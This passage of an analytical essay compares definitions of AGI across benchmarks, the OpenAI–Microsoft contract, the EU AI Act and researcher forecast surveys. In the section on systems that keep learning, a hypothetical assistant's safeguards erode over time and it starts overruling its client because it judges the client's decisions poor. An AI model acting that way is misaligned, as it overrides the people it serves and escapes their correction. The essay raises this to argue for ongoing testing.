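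In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd gives a good reason to compare AI with skilled adults. Employers don't hire people at random. An AI with a narrower range than people will remain a tool that makes workers more productive, but one that could do almost everything skilled people do would be more like an additional worker. It could also do AI research and so speed up the development of its successors. Someone who uses "AGI" to warn of such changes should therefore compare machines with professionals. This argument gives a psychologist much less reason to do so, because a person can be intelligent without having a profession.

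Burnell and colleagues would recruit a representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school, and work out what percentage of them a system beats at each of the ten faculties. They have not yet scored any real system. They suggest that a system above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty taken separately, but far fewer people are above the median on all ten than on any one. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above it on all ten. The real proportion must be higher, because people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, but it would still be well below half. A system could therefore fall short of the median in one faculty and still be more capable overall than most of the sample.

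Tools affect human performance as a harness affects an AI system's. One reader of Todd's essay objected that human ability varies enormously with the tools and time allowed. A mathematician can do far more with pencil and paper than without, and far more again with mathematical software. Burnell and colleagues would give people the same tools as the AI system, which is fair. But an employer would then learn how people perform under test conditions, when its own staff might have better software.

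### Claims that AGI has arrived

Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim is a reconstruction of an argument that was common between 2023 and 2025, not a quotation. Aguilera Briones first graded five families of definition on how well they could settle such a claim in public, then applied each of them to it.

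| What the family counts | Can be tested | Requires breadth | Explicit about autonomy | Clear standard of comparison | Stable over time | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if the tasks are accepted as broad enough |
| Replacement of workers | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
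| Position on a scale of levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No, only "emerging" |
| Profile of human abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Efficiency in acquiring skills | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |

A sixth position gives no verdict because it denies that AGI has any single definition. The performance family is the only one that supports the claim, and it also has the worst grades, though Aguilera Briones says that this doesn't make the stricter definitions true. The weak grades help to explain the claim's appeal. "Better than a well-educated adult" sounds like Hendrycks and colleagues' much stricter standard, but supporters of the claim can choose the tasks after seeing the results.

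Supporters can reply that the stricter definitions are too demanding. If a system already does most of what an educated adult is paid to do, it seems fussy to require that it also have an educated adult's memory. Aguilera Briones accepts that this reply has force, but calls it an argument about which definition should have authority and says supporters should make that argument openly.

Aguilera Briones alone chose, sorted and graded the definitions, so the performance family's grades partly reflect how Aguilera Briones described that family. For example, Morris and colleagues' definition also measures performance on tasks, but Aguilera Briones put it in a separate family. Including it in the performance family would have given that family both a yes and a no. The definitions still disagreed when Aguilera Briones tried another grouping, but Aguilera Briones calls this a limited check because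 the same person devised both groupings.

The evidence is also dated, since it comes from sources from 2024 and 2025. The last "no" in the table was based on low ARC-AGI-2 scores, and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 would make that verdict much less secure. It would depend on which harness the judge accepted and whether the judge considered success at these puzzles enough, which the ARC Prize Foundation evidently does not.

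Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in *Nature* in 2026 that human-level intelligence is already here. They hold that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every field, since no human being has either. This is a persuasive objection to definitions that require expertise in everything. It is a weaker objection to the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, which mostly requires things that ordinary educated adults can do, such as remembering yesterday's conversation.

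A defender of Chen and his co-authors could answer that people with severe amnesia can still reason and hold a conversation, and that hardly anyone would deny they are intelligent. That seems right. But someone with severe amnesia would struggle to run a building project, so an employer has good reason to care about memory even if a philosopher asking whether machines can think does not.

Early in 2026, Todd disagreed with people who said that Claude Code and GPT-5.3 were already AGI. By Todd's account, the systems available then were worse than almost everyone at managing projects that lasted more than a couple of days, navigating visually, dealing with people who were trying to cheat them, and learning from long experience. Some enthusiasts say that the raw intelligence is already there and only needs the right harness. Todd doubts this, and replies that we don't have AGI until somebody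 builds that harness. The same reasoning implies that once the harness exists, the system should get credit for what it can do with it, which favors Astra's higher score. Todd's list also predates Astra and needs rechecking as systems improve, because the argument works only as long as some important weaknesses remain.

Todd also worries that if people hear that AGI is here and see life go on much as before, they may conclude that AGI was never a big deal and ignore warnings about more capable systems. This is a reason to be careful about how AGI is announced, but it isn't evidence about what the systems can do.

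Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, has suggested that a kind of AGI may already exist because the company's model Claude can code about as well as its best engineers. Fletcher and Khan think that parity in one field shows only specialized competence. They point out that Google's search engine has recalled more than any person for at least a decade, and nobody calls it AGI. The comparison somewhat understates Claude's breadth, since it can also write a letter or explain a contract, but coding ability alone doesn't establish that breadth. The argument continued after Astra's release, when Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of Hendrycks's co-authors, disputed within days that the model was AGI.

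### Systems that keep learning

Morris and colleagues judge systems by their capabilities rather than the processes behind them, and Burnell and colleagues likewise disregard how a system stores its memories. The causal objection that separated the two travel assistants therefore applies to AGI too, since two systems could do equally well on every test but differ in whether they keep learning after their developers release them.

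Suppose two hypothetical office assistants both meet Hendrycks and colleagues' standard for AGI. The frozen assistant has fixed weights and keeps a file of notes, which its harness feeds back to it. The learning assistant adjusts its weights every night based on the day's work. Both can recall a client's preferences a month later. Hendrycks and colleagues might call the notes a contortion, and they mention a module that continually adjusts a model's weights as one possible remedy for poor memory. But a tester who looked only at what the assistants remembered would count both as AGI.

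The frozen assistant and the learning assistant pose different problems of alignment, the task of making an AI system behave as people intend. Developers can test the frozen assistant before release, and its weights will be the same next year. Its notes may still make it misbehave, but its operator can read or delete them. The learning assistant will have different weights in June from those developers tested in January. Suppose each night's learning has a one in 1,000 chance of weakening its refusal to share confidential files. The chance of this happening at least once in a year is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31 percent. Developers would need to keep testing it, control what it learns from, and save earlier copies to restore if needed.

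Learning can also change what a system does without changing its goal. Suppose the learning assistant is meant to serve its client's interests. It may start to overrule the client if it comes to believe that the client makes terrible decisions. Its developers would have to make sure that its goals led to acceptable behavior even under beliefs that nobody had thought to test. If it could also reflect on its goals and revise them, they would have to hope that it kept the good ones. The frozen assistant could reach the same conclusion about its client during a long task, but if that conclusion were stored only in its notes, erasing them would undo the change.

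People who disagree about the danger of AGI may therefore be thinking of different systems. Someone picturing the frozen assistant thinks of a tool that people might misuse, while someone picturing the learning assistant thinks of something more like a new colleague whose opinions could change. Both could be right about the system they have in mind. Some people have suggested calling the learning kind "sapient AI" or "artificial individuals". Others would rather list the features that matter, such as whether a system learns after release, has goals of its own or runs without human prompting.

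The list is probably more useful, since a system can have one of these features without the others. An employer who only wants to know whether the assistants can do the accounts this week can still call both of them AGI. But the assistants' developers can't tell from that label whether last year's safety tests still apply.

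## The OpenAI–Microsoft contract and the EU AI Act: definitions with legal consequences

A developer who finds "AGI" too vague can list specific features instead. Two companies that have signed a contract containing the term can replace it only if both agree, and one of them may stand to lose billions of dollars if the term applies. Microsoft and OpenAI were in this position for years, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, regulates AI models of broad ability without mentioning AGI.

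When rights or duties depend on a definition, people must be able to apply it using evidence they can get, and someone needs the authority to settle disagreements about it. The definition should also be hard to manipulate, since each party will want the result that benefits it. A speed limit of 65 miles an hour meets all three requirements well, although it penalizes a careful driver who exceeds it on an empty road and permits a reckless one to drive at 65 in fog. A rule to "drive at a reasonable speed" fits the purpose better but leaves much more to argue about in court.

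### What OpenAI and Microsoft agreed

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, a year after OpenAI's charter defined AGI by economically valuable work. OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. According to the programmer Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the arrangement that followed would void Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

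The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is almost identical to the wording in OpenAI's charter, which the company wrote to explain its mission to the public. In the contract, the definition determined when Microsoft would lose its license.

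The definition of AGI was poorly suited to a contract, because even researchers find it hard to test and the parties could sue over any unclear word. For years OpenAI also stated on its website that its own nonprofit board would decide when it had reached AGI, which left the decision to one of the two parties. Willison quotes a 2023 passage in which the columnist Matt Levine imagines how this could end, with OpenAI building a superintelligence, paying its investors the capped return they had agreed to, and saying "bye".

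### The $100 billion threshold

In December 2024, the news site The Information reported on a previously undisclosed 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, described in documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors. Under the agreement, as Willison quotes the report, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

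Press accounts differ on whether the profit test replaced OpenAI's older definition or added to it. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* calls the test a stark departure from OpenAI's public definition, and many readers took it for a replacement. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes it as an addition, so that a system would have to outperform people at most commercially valuable work and also be able to earn the required profit. The Decoder's reading seems more likely, because "only when" introduces a necessary condition, which doesn't rule out others.

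The difference matters because the two criteria can give opposite answers. Suppose a company makes a profit of $20 billion a year from a system that only chooses which advertisements to show people online. It also owns a general system that does most paid work better than people, without supervision. Customers pay $60 billion a year for the general system, but it costs $70 billion to run.

| Criterion | Advertising system | General system |
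|---|---|---|
| Capability alone | Not AGI | AGI |
| Profit alone | AGI, since it can earn $100 billion in five years | Not AGI |
| Both required | Not AGI | Not AGI |

Now suppose cheaper chips halve the cost of running the general system. It then makes a profit of $25 billion a year and can earn $100 billion in four years, so it meets both criteria although nobody has changed the model. It may stop meeting them if a competitor then starts a price war, so the criteria are absurd as an account of what a machine can do.

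The definition is much less absurd as a term in an investment contract. The figure was the total that the earliest investors could ever receive, so the clause meant, in effect, that OpenAI could not declare AGI and leave before its technology could pay them off. Microsoft needed protection from a partner that could end the license by announcing AGI, and tying AGI to a large sum of money provided some, without requiring a good theory of intelligence.

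The threshold was also less exact than it looked. Accountants can report past profits, but "the ability to generate" profits is a forecast that depends on prices, competitors and the time allowed. OpenAI was losing money at the time and, according to The Decoder, didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. It could have argued that a system was able to earn $100 billion long before the system had earned any of it. A company can also make its profits look larger or smaller by changing its prices or research spending. A test based on profits already paid out would have left less room for argument, though it might have been met far too late to serve OpenAI's mission.

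### A panel of experts, and then fixed dates

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced new terms with Microsoft. An independent panel of experts must now verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI, which OpenAI could previously decide alone.

The announcement didn't specify who would sit on the panel, who would choose them, or what criteria they would apply. The Decoder complained that the companies with the most at stake would still make the decision. That may be too harsh, since commercial arbitrators often judge honestly even though the parties appoint them. But even honest experts would have had to interpret a vague definition. Some might have compared models with the median worker and others with the best one, so the result could have depended on who sat on the panel. On the announced terms, the panel's role was to verify a declaration by OpenAI, so Microsoft couldn't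 have asked it for a ruling.

The companies also made less depend on whether AGI had been reached. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first, so this part of the contract would work even if nobody ever agreed on what AGI was. Verification would still have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's exclusive position as the cloud provider for access to OpenAI's models, but a wrong or late decision would have done much less damage than under the 2019 terms.

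The October terms gave Microsoft the right to pursue AGI independently. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before any declaration of AGI, its models would be subject to limits on compute, the amount of calculation used in training. An advantage of limiting compute is that Microsoft could measure it during training.

In February 2026, a joint statement published by OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement. The table compares the terms.

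| Term | 2019 contract | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether AGI exists | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel verifies it | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | For technology before AGI | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Rights to research methods | No separate term announced | Until verified AGI or 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
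| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | None announced | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

AGI probably no longer determines the main payments and licenses between OpenAI and Microsoft, but only the companies know whether the term remains in their contract. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* stated that the AGI clause was gone, and The Verge drew the same conclusion. Willison did too, "as far as I can tell", because the announcement described OpenAI's payments as "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". That wording strongly supports this reading for the payments, and the license to models and products has a fixed end date. But the companies have announced nothing about the clause itself. The April announcement doesn't mention AGI, and it doesn't mention research methods, the one kind of technology for which AGI could have ended Microsoft's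 rights before 2032 under the October terms.

The companies got rid of the problem by replacing the word with dates and a sum of money, as an eliminativist would recommend. They didn't need to agree on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI or ever would. Dates work here because both companies mostly wanted to know how long they would be paid and what they could sell. But the original clause was meant to keep an extremely powerful system out of a single company's hands, and dates can't do that because nobody can know in advance what year such a system will arrive.

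AGI may still appear in other contracts. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* repeats a report by The Information that part of Amazon's contribution to a $110 billion funding round could depend on whether OpenAI sells shares to the public or achieves AGI. If so, Amazon and OpenAI will also have to agree on what counts as AGI, unless the public sale comes first. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has called claims to have reached AGI "senseless benchmark hacking" and would instead look for 10 percent growth in the world economy. Altman called AGI a "near-term thing" after the funding round. The two men evidently have different events in mind, although until April a contract between their companies depended on the term.

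### Promises without a test

OpenAI has also made public commitments about AGI, in looser terms than Microsoft would have accepted in a contract. Its charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The charter doesn't specify who estimates that chance or who judges whether a rival is safety-conscious enough, and outsiders have no obvious way to enforce the promise. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that a set of principles Altman published in April 2026 puts less weight on AGI and more on present problems.

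Musk claimed in court that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, partly by violating its mission to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. The Information reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told jurors that "this isn’t a technical case" and barred both sides from going into detail about the dangers of AGI. The court had to decide whether somebody had broken a promise, and a court can often do that without defining every word in the promise. If a charity raises money to cure a disease and its directors spend it on themselves, nobody has to define "cure". A court would need a definition of AGI if the dispute were about whether OpenAI had already built it, which the Microsoft clause might have forced a court to decide.

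### How the EU avoided the word

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates "general-purpose AI models". Article 3 defines such a model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems or applications. The definition applies however the developer brings the model to market, but excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release.

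The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model has little to do with AGI. The definition in Article 3 includes no comparison with human beings, and it doesn't require a model to be autonomous or make money. Many language models that nobody would call AGI therefore meet it. An AGI that a laboratory built and kept for its own research might for a time fall outside the definition, because models not yet on the market are excluded.

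Developers of these models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act imposes further duties for models with "systemic risk", including testing them for dangerous behavior, reducing the risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the models from theft. A model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

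On its own, that phrase would be open to the same arguments as "most economically valuable work". But under Article 51, officials presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its benchmark results, the kinds of data it handles and its number of users.

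In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines with an indicative criterion for "significant generality". Under this criterion, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose this figure because it is roughly the amount of computation needed to train a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a large amount of data.

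A developer can estimate training compute by a common rule of thumb:

- C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text, such as words or parts of words) in the training data. The three language models in this table are hypothetical, and each is trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| Parameters | Approximate training compute | Position under the indicative thresholds |
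|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 9 × 10²² FLOP | Just below the criterion for a general-purpose model |
| 70 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | A general-purpose model, with no presumption of systemic risk |
| 400 billion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | A general-purpose model, presumed to carry systemic risk |

The Commission's examples show that the criterion alone does not decide whether a model is general-purpose. A language model trained on a broad range of text with 10²⁴ FLOP is a general-purpose model. A model trained only to transcribe speech is not, even if it generates text and exceeds the threshold, because it can do only a narrow kind of task. Models for playing chess or forecasting the weather do not qualify either, however much compute was used to train them, because they don't produce language, images or video of the relevant kind. A model that falls short of the criterion can still be general-purpose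 if it shows significant generality.

### What a count of operations gains and loses

A developer can estimate compute before training begins, without choosing a benchmark or recruiting a sample of skilled adults, so it knows which duties to prepare for. Regulators can check the figure against records of the chips used and how long they ran. A company can easily stay under the threshold by training with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but it would generally get a better model by using more compute. Choosing a more convenient definition of AGI requires no such sacrifice in performance.

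The law is concerned with what models can do, and compute is an imperfect guide to that. A model trained on poor data may be mediocre but still exceed the threshold because its training run was huge. Better training methods can also let a capable model fall below the threshold. If they halved the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, matching a model that takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP today would take only 2.5 × 10²⁴ in three years, and the presumption would not apply to the new model.

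The Act seems to accept this in one respect, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which would be better in three years. But a model that can help someone attack a power station doesn't become harmless when a stronger model appears, so the capability definition may be at fault as well as the number.

A developer can improve a model's results without using more training compute, by letting it work longer on each problem or giving it a better harness. A regulator who looked only at training would miss these improvements. GPT-6 Astra, for example, got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 with the same training compute.

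Officials can correct errors in both directions, since a developer can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. They can also revise the threshold as technology changes. A legal definition of AI can use a crude number to settle most cases quickly, as long as someone has the power to review the rest. As far as anyone outside the two companies knows, the reported profit threshold had no provision for such review, and a general system that ran at a loss would have failed it.

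A rough proxy that raises false alarms is also much easier to accept in the Act than it would have been in the contract. If a model is wrongly presumed to carry systemic risk, its developer has to do some testing and paperwork that it could have avoided. If the panel had wrongly found that OpenAI had reached AGI, Microsoft could have lost a license worth billions, and the harm would have been hard to undo even if the panel changed its mind.

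### Two official definitions of an agent

Official definitions of "agent" differ even more, partly because some of them are old. The US E-SIGN Act of 2000 defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records, without review by an individual at the time. The definition doesn't require the program to have its own goal, plan or learn, so a script that accepts every order on a shop's website qualifies.

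The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which thirty countries commissioned from a large group of experts, defines "AI agent" much more narrowly. The term covers general-purpose AI that can plan how to achieve goals, adapt as it works through multi-step tasks, and act on its environment, for instance by creating files or using the web, with little or no human oversight.

The research system that works overnight is an agent under both definitions, but the order script is an agent only under the American law. If a user approves each purchase that a language model proposes, the model isn't acting as an electronic agent when it makes them, because the user has reviewed them. Whether it is an agent by the experts' definition depends on how closely the user is paying attention.

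These definitions address different problems. Before 2000, a customer might have tried to escape a contract on the grounds that no person at the shop had agreed to it. The American law prevents this by providing that a contract isn't invalid merely because an electronic agent took part in forming it, so long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The experts wanted to describe a new source of danger. If Congress adopted their definition, contracts made by simple order scripts would lose the law's protection, and if the experts adopted the American one, their warnings about agents would apply to almost every online shop. This is a clear case for using different definitions for different purposes.

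The EU's AI Act doesn't define "AI agent", but its definition of "AI system" covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy", so most language-model agents fall under the Act. The duties that apply depend on the model inside the agent and on what people use the agent for.

### The values inside a definition

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that choosing a definition of intelligence is a political matter as well as a technical one. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates. "Healthy" works the same way, because a doctor who calls a patient healthy reports some facts about the patient's body and assumes that it is good for a body to be that way. Similarly, anyone who decides which abilities count toward AGI has to decide which abilities are worth having.

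This is unusually explicit in OpenAI's definition, which refers to economic value. Childcare counts as economically valuable work when a nanny does it for a wage, but hardly counts when a parent does it at home. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find similar priorities in a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, in which an AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months, and in Nils Nilsson's "employment test", which measures progress by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably.

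A less obvious choice in defining general intelligence is whether to include physical tasks. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested testing whether a machine can enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. Morris and colleagues' levels of AGI leave out physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see no practical reason for this, because checking whether a robot has made coffee is no harder than checking whether a program has written a good essay. If researchers aim for these levels, they will have less reason to build machines that help with housework or nursing.

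Some researchers present their definitions as neutral, offering a shared vocabulary or a standard way to compare systems without saying what is worth achieving. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare this to using *g* as shorthand for scores that correlate, without assuming that a single ability causes them, but they doubt that the neutrality lasts. Morris and colleagues set out to provide a common language, but they go on to make a value judgment, and seemingly a good one, by arguing that tests should include things people value besides money, even where these are hard to measure.

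Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also recall an old complaint about intelligence tests, that "intelligence is what the tests test". This is a serious objection in psychology, because psychologists want to know whether their tests measure something that exists independently of the tests. Lawyers, however, are used to categories defined by a test. A country may treat as a tax resident anyone who spends 183 days there in a year. People ask whether that rule is fair and who made it, not whether it measures true residence. If AGI is a legal category, the right questions about its definition are also whether it is fair and who made it, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want these questions asked. They write that when large corporations alone promote their visions of AGI, whose values win becomes a matter of power "divorced from legitimacy".

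Not every statement about AGI is a political opinion. Once a contract or a law has fixed the test, whether a system passes is a matter of fact, whatever its owner wants. People's values affect the earlier decisions about what to test for and how much it would matter to pass or fail a system wrongly.

### Several goals in place of one

All three writers also worked on *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, which has sixteen authors and argues that researchers should give up AGI as their field's overall goal and pursue many specific scientific, engineering and social goals instead.

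One reason is the "illusion of consensus", in which people seem to share a goal because they all use the same word. The paper also describes a "goal lottery", in which incentives or luck lead researchers to adopt a goal that has little merit of its own. Its example is OpenAI's emphasis on economic value. The paper uses "generality debt" to mean relying on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what the tool is for. For example, a hospital that buys a general assistant may find out only later that nobody tested it on the hospital's own patients.

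This pluralism differs from keeping several definitions of AGI, perhaps one for labor statistics and another for safety rules. These authors would prefer that a laboratory aim at something like faster diagnosis of a particular disease, or better translation for a language with few speakers, and be able to find out whether it had succeeded.

The paper considers keeping AGI as a goal and defining it better. It concedes that Morris and colleagues make some progress toward this by separating disagreements that earlier accounts had conflated, and that it can't rule out further success. But it argues that people generally want AGI as a goal because they want one vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many. It adds that "intelligence" and "generality" sound so beneficial that careful definitions won't stop interested parties from using the words to ask for money and power.

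The last point is convincing about publicity, but less so as an argument against aiming for general systems. A company may build one model for a thousand uses because that is cheaper than building a thousand models, and it would have that reason even if it never used the term "AGI". The EU's lawmakers dropped the term but still found they needed a legal category for models that can do many things.

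The paper's suggested replacement is less convincing. If researchers must have one overarching goal, the paper proposes "supporting and benefiting human beings", but almost any company could claim to be doing that already. The paper anticipates this objection and correctly points out that there are established ways to study whether a technology meets the needs of patients or customers. But those studies start by choosing particular people and particular needs, so the specific goals would guide the research, rather than the overarching one.

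### Who gets to choose the definition

The same paper recommends pluralism about goals, but it also contains an objection to pluralism about definitions. When people understand a goal differently, developers can engage in "conceptual arbitrage", letting the public hear one meaning while they work toward another. OpenAI is an obvious example, because its public charter described AGI by what a system can do, while documents for its investors set a threshold in dollars. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have since said that they want a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and that they will "define what that means" when the time comes. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before OpenAI announced a contract in which much depended on the term.

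A single official definition for the whole world could stop people from switching between definitions, which is why a monist might want one, but whoever wrote it would still have their own interests. If the industry's largest companies had the most influence, they would probably prefer a threshold that no product reached until it suited them. A mistake in the definition would also affect contracts, research funding and safety law at once.

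But the monist has an advantage, because a single published definition makes it easier for outsiders to notice changes and hold two companies' claims to the same standard. The investors' definition stayed out of public view until a reporter obtained the documents, so comparing published definitions would not have revealed it.

Whether the party that benefits from a definition can change it alone seems to matter more than how many definitions there are. OpenAI can't rewrite its contract without Microsoft's consent, and a model's developer can't change the EU's threshold. Either company could lobby for a change, but it would have to persuade somebody else. OpenAI's plan to define an AI researcher in 2028 has no such check. A contract between two companies is still a limited check, because Microsoft bargained to protect its own license and share of the revenue. Nobody in the negotiations was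 responsible for asking whether $100 billion in profits was a sensible measure of when a technology should stop belonging to investors and start belonging, as the charter put it, to "all of humanity".

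## Forecasts of AGI: how the wording of the question moves the date

Forecasters have to decide which event they are predicting before they can estimate its date, whereas OpenAI and Microsoft could stop arguing about what AGI was by writing dates into their contract. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about when machines would outperform people at everything. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047 when the question was about tasks, but by 2116 when it was about occupations.

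### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. It based its forecast for tasks on 1,714 answers and its forecast for occupations on 774.

The question about tasks was when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would be feasible. HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The question about occupations was about "full automation of labor", which means that every occupation is fully automatable. An occupation is fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". For both questions, respondents were told to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. They were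 also told to "think feasibility, not adoption", so neither date is a forecast of when people will lose their jobs.

Each respondent gave three points, each pairing a year with a probability. Grace and her co-authors fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50 percent. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 90, 50 and 10 percent, the average is 50 percent and the group's date is 2047, although only one of the three would have chosen that year.

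AI Impacts has run the survey four times. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports the results of the latest round, which the group carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

| Survey | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
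| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Only about 10 percent of the people invited to the 2024 round responded, and 1,580 respondents remained after screening. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues the sample is drawn from.

### Why the dates are so far apart

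The gap is strange because the event forecast to come later seems to be the easier one. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and an occupation is a collection of tasks, then machines can do every occupation too. Full automation of labor should therefore be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year, so its forecast date should be no later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* calls the gap surprising, and its authors write that they do not know what causes it.

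One explanation is that respondents had different events in mind, because the definition doesn't specify how large a task can be. Someone who reads "task" as a short, well-defined job, such as drafting a letter or stitching a wound, can believe that machines will do all tasks long before they can run a hospital ward for a year. For someone who counts running the ward as a task, the two events are nearly the same.

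The questions also differed in what they led respondents to consider before giving a date. Respondents to the question about occupations first had to predict when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought of a job that is very hard to automate will probably give a late date for all jobs. The question about HLMI didn't ask for the hardest task, so respondents may have been thinking of typical ones. It isn't obvious which group was mistaken, because people who forget the hard cases will give dates that are too early, while people who dwell on one unusual job may give dates that are too late.

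Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption". We can roughly estimate how much this could matter. The forecast probability of full automation of labor rises from 10 percent in 2037 to 50 percent in 2116, or about half a percentage point a year. If respondents thought there was a 10 percent chance of a disaster that would stop AI research, dropping the assumption would lower a forecast of 50 percent to 45 percent. At half a point a year, that would delay the date by about ten years, which is substantial but much less than the 69-year gap between the two forecasts.

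The same arithmetic shows that a gap in years can exaggerate a disagreement, because when a forecast rises slowly, a small change in probability moves the date by many years. But the two groups did disagree, since on a straight line between the published points, the chance of full automation of labor by 2047 would be about 15 percent, compared with 50 percent for HLMI.

A survey by Grace and colleagues found that AI researchers' forecasts depend on how the question is asked, even when the event stays the same. Half of the respondents gave the probability of HLMI within a fixed number of years, and half gave the year by which it would reach a fixed probability. Respondents asked for probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, while those asked for years put it 17 years away. The survey assigned the two formats at random, so differences between the groups of respondents are unlikely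 to explain the gap.

The gap between tasks and occupations is probably partly a framing effect of this kind. The 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* discussed the gap under the heading "Framing effect", while the published version uses the more cautious heading "Differences". The caution seems right, because the survey changed the event, the preceding questions and the assumption about disruption together. Separating these causes would require asking about occupations without the list of jobs and with the same assumption about disruption as in the question about tasks.

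Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the date for full automation of labor moved 28 years later. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, calls the two questions "logically similar". If they measured the same expectation, their dates should have moved in roughly the same way, so the difference is another reason to treat the forecasts with caution.

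### A threshold that doubles the wait

Giving the same people two thresholds is a cleaner test of how a definition affects a forecast. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought AI could already automate 21.5 percent of the tasks people are paid to do, and that this would rise to 60 percent in ten years. Respondents gave even odds that AI could automate 90 percent of these tasks in 25 years and 99 percent in 50 years.

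Raising the threshold from automating 90 percent of paid tasks to 99 percent therefore doubled the predicted wait. Two writers who defined AGI by these different thresholds could take their dates from the same survey and still disagree by 25 years. Readers can easily overlook such a difference when definitions use words such as "most" and "virtually all".

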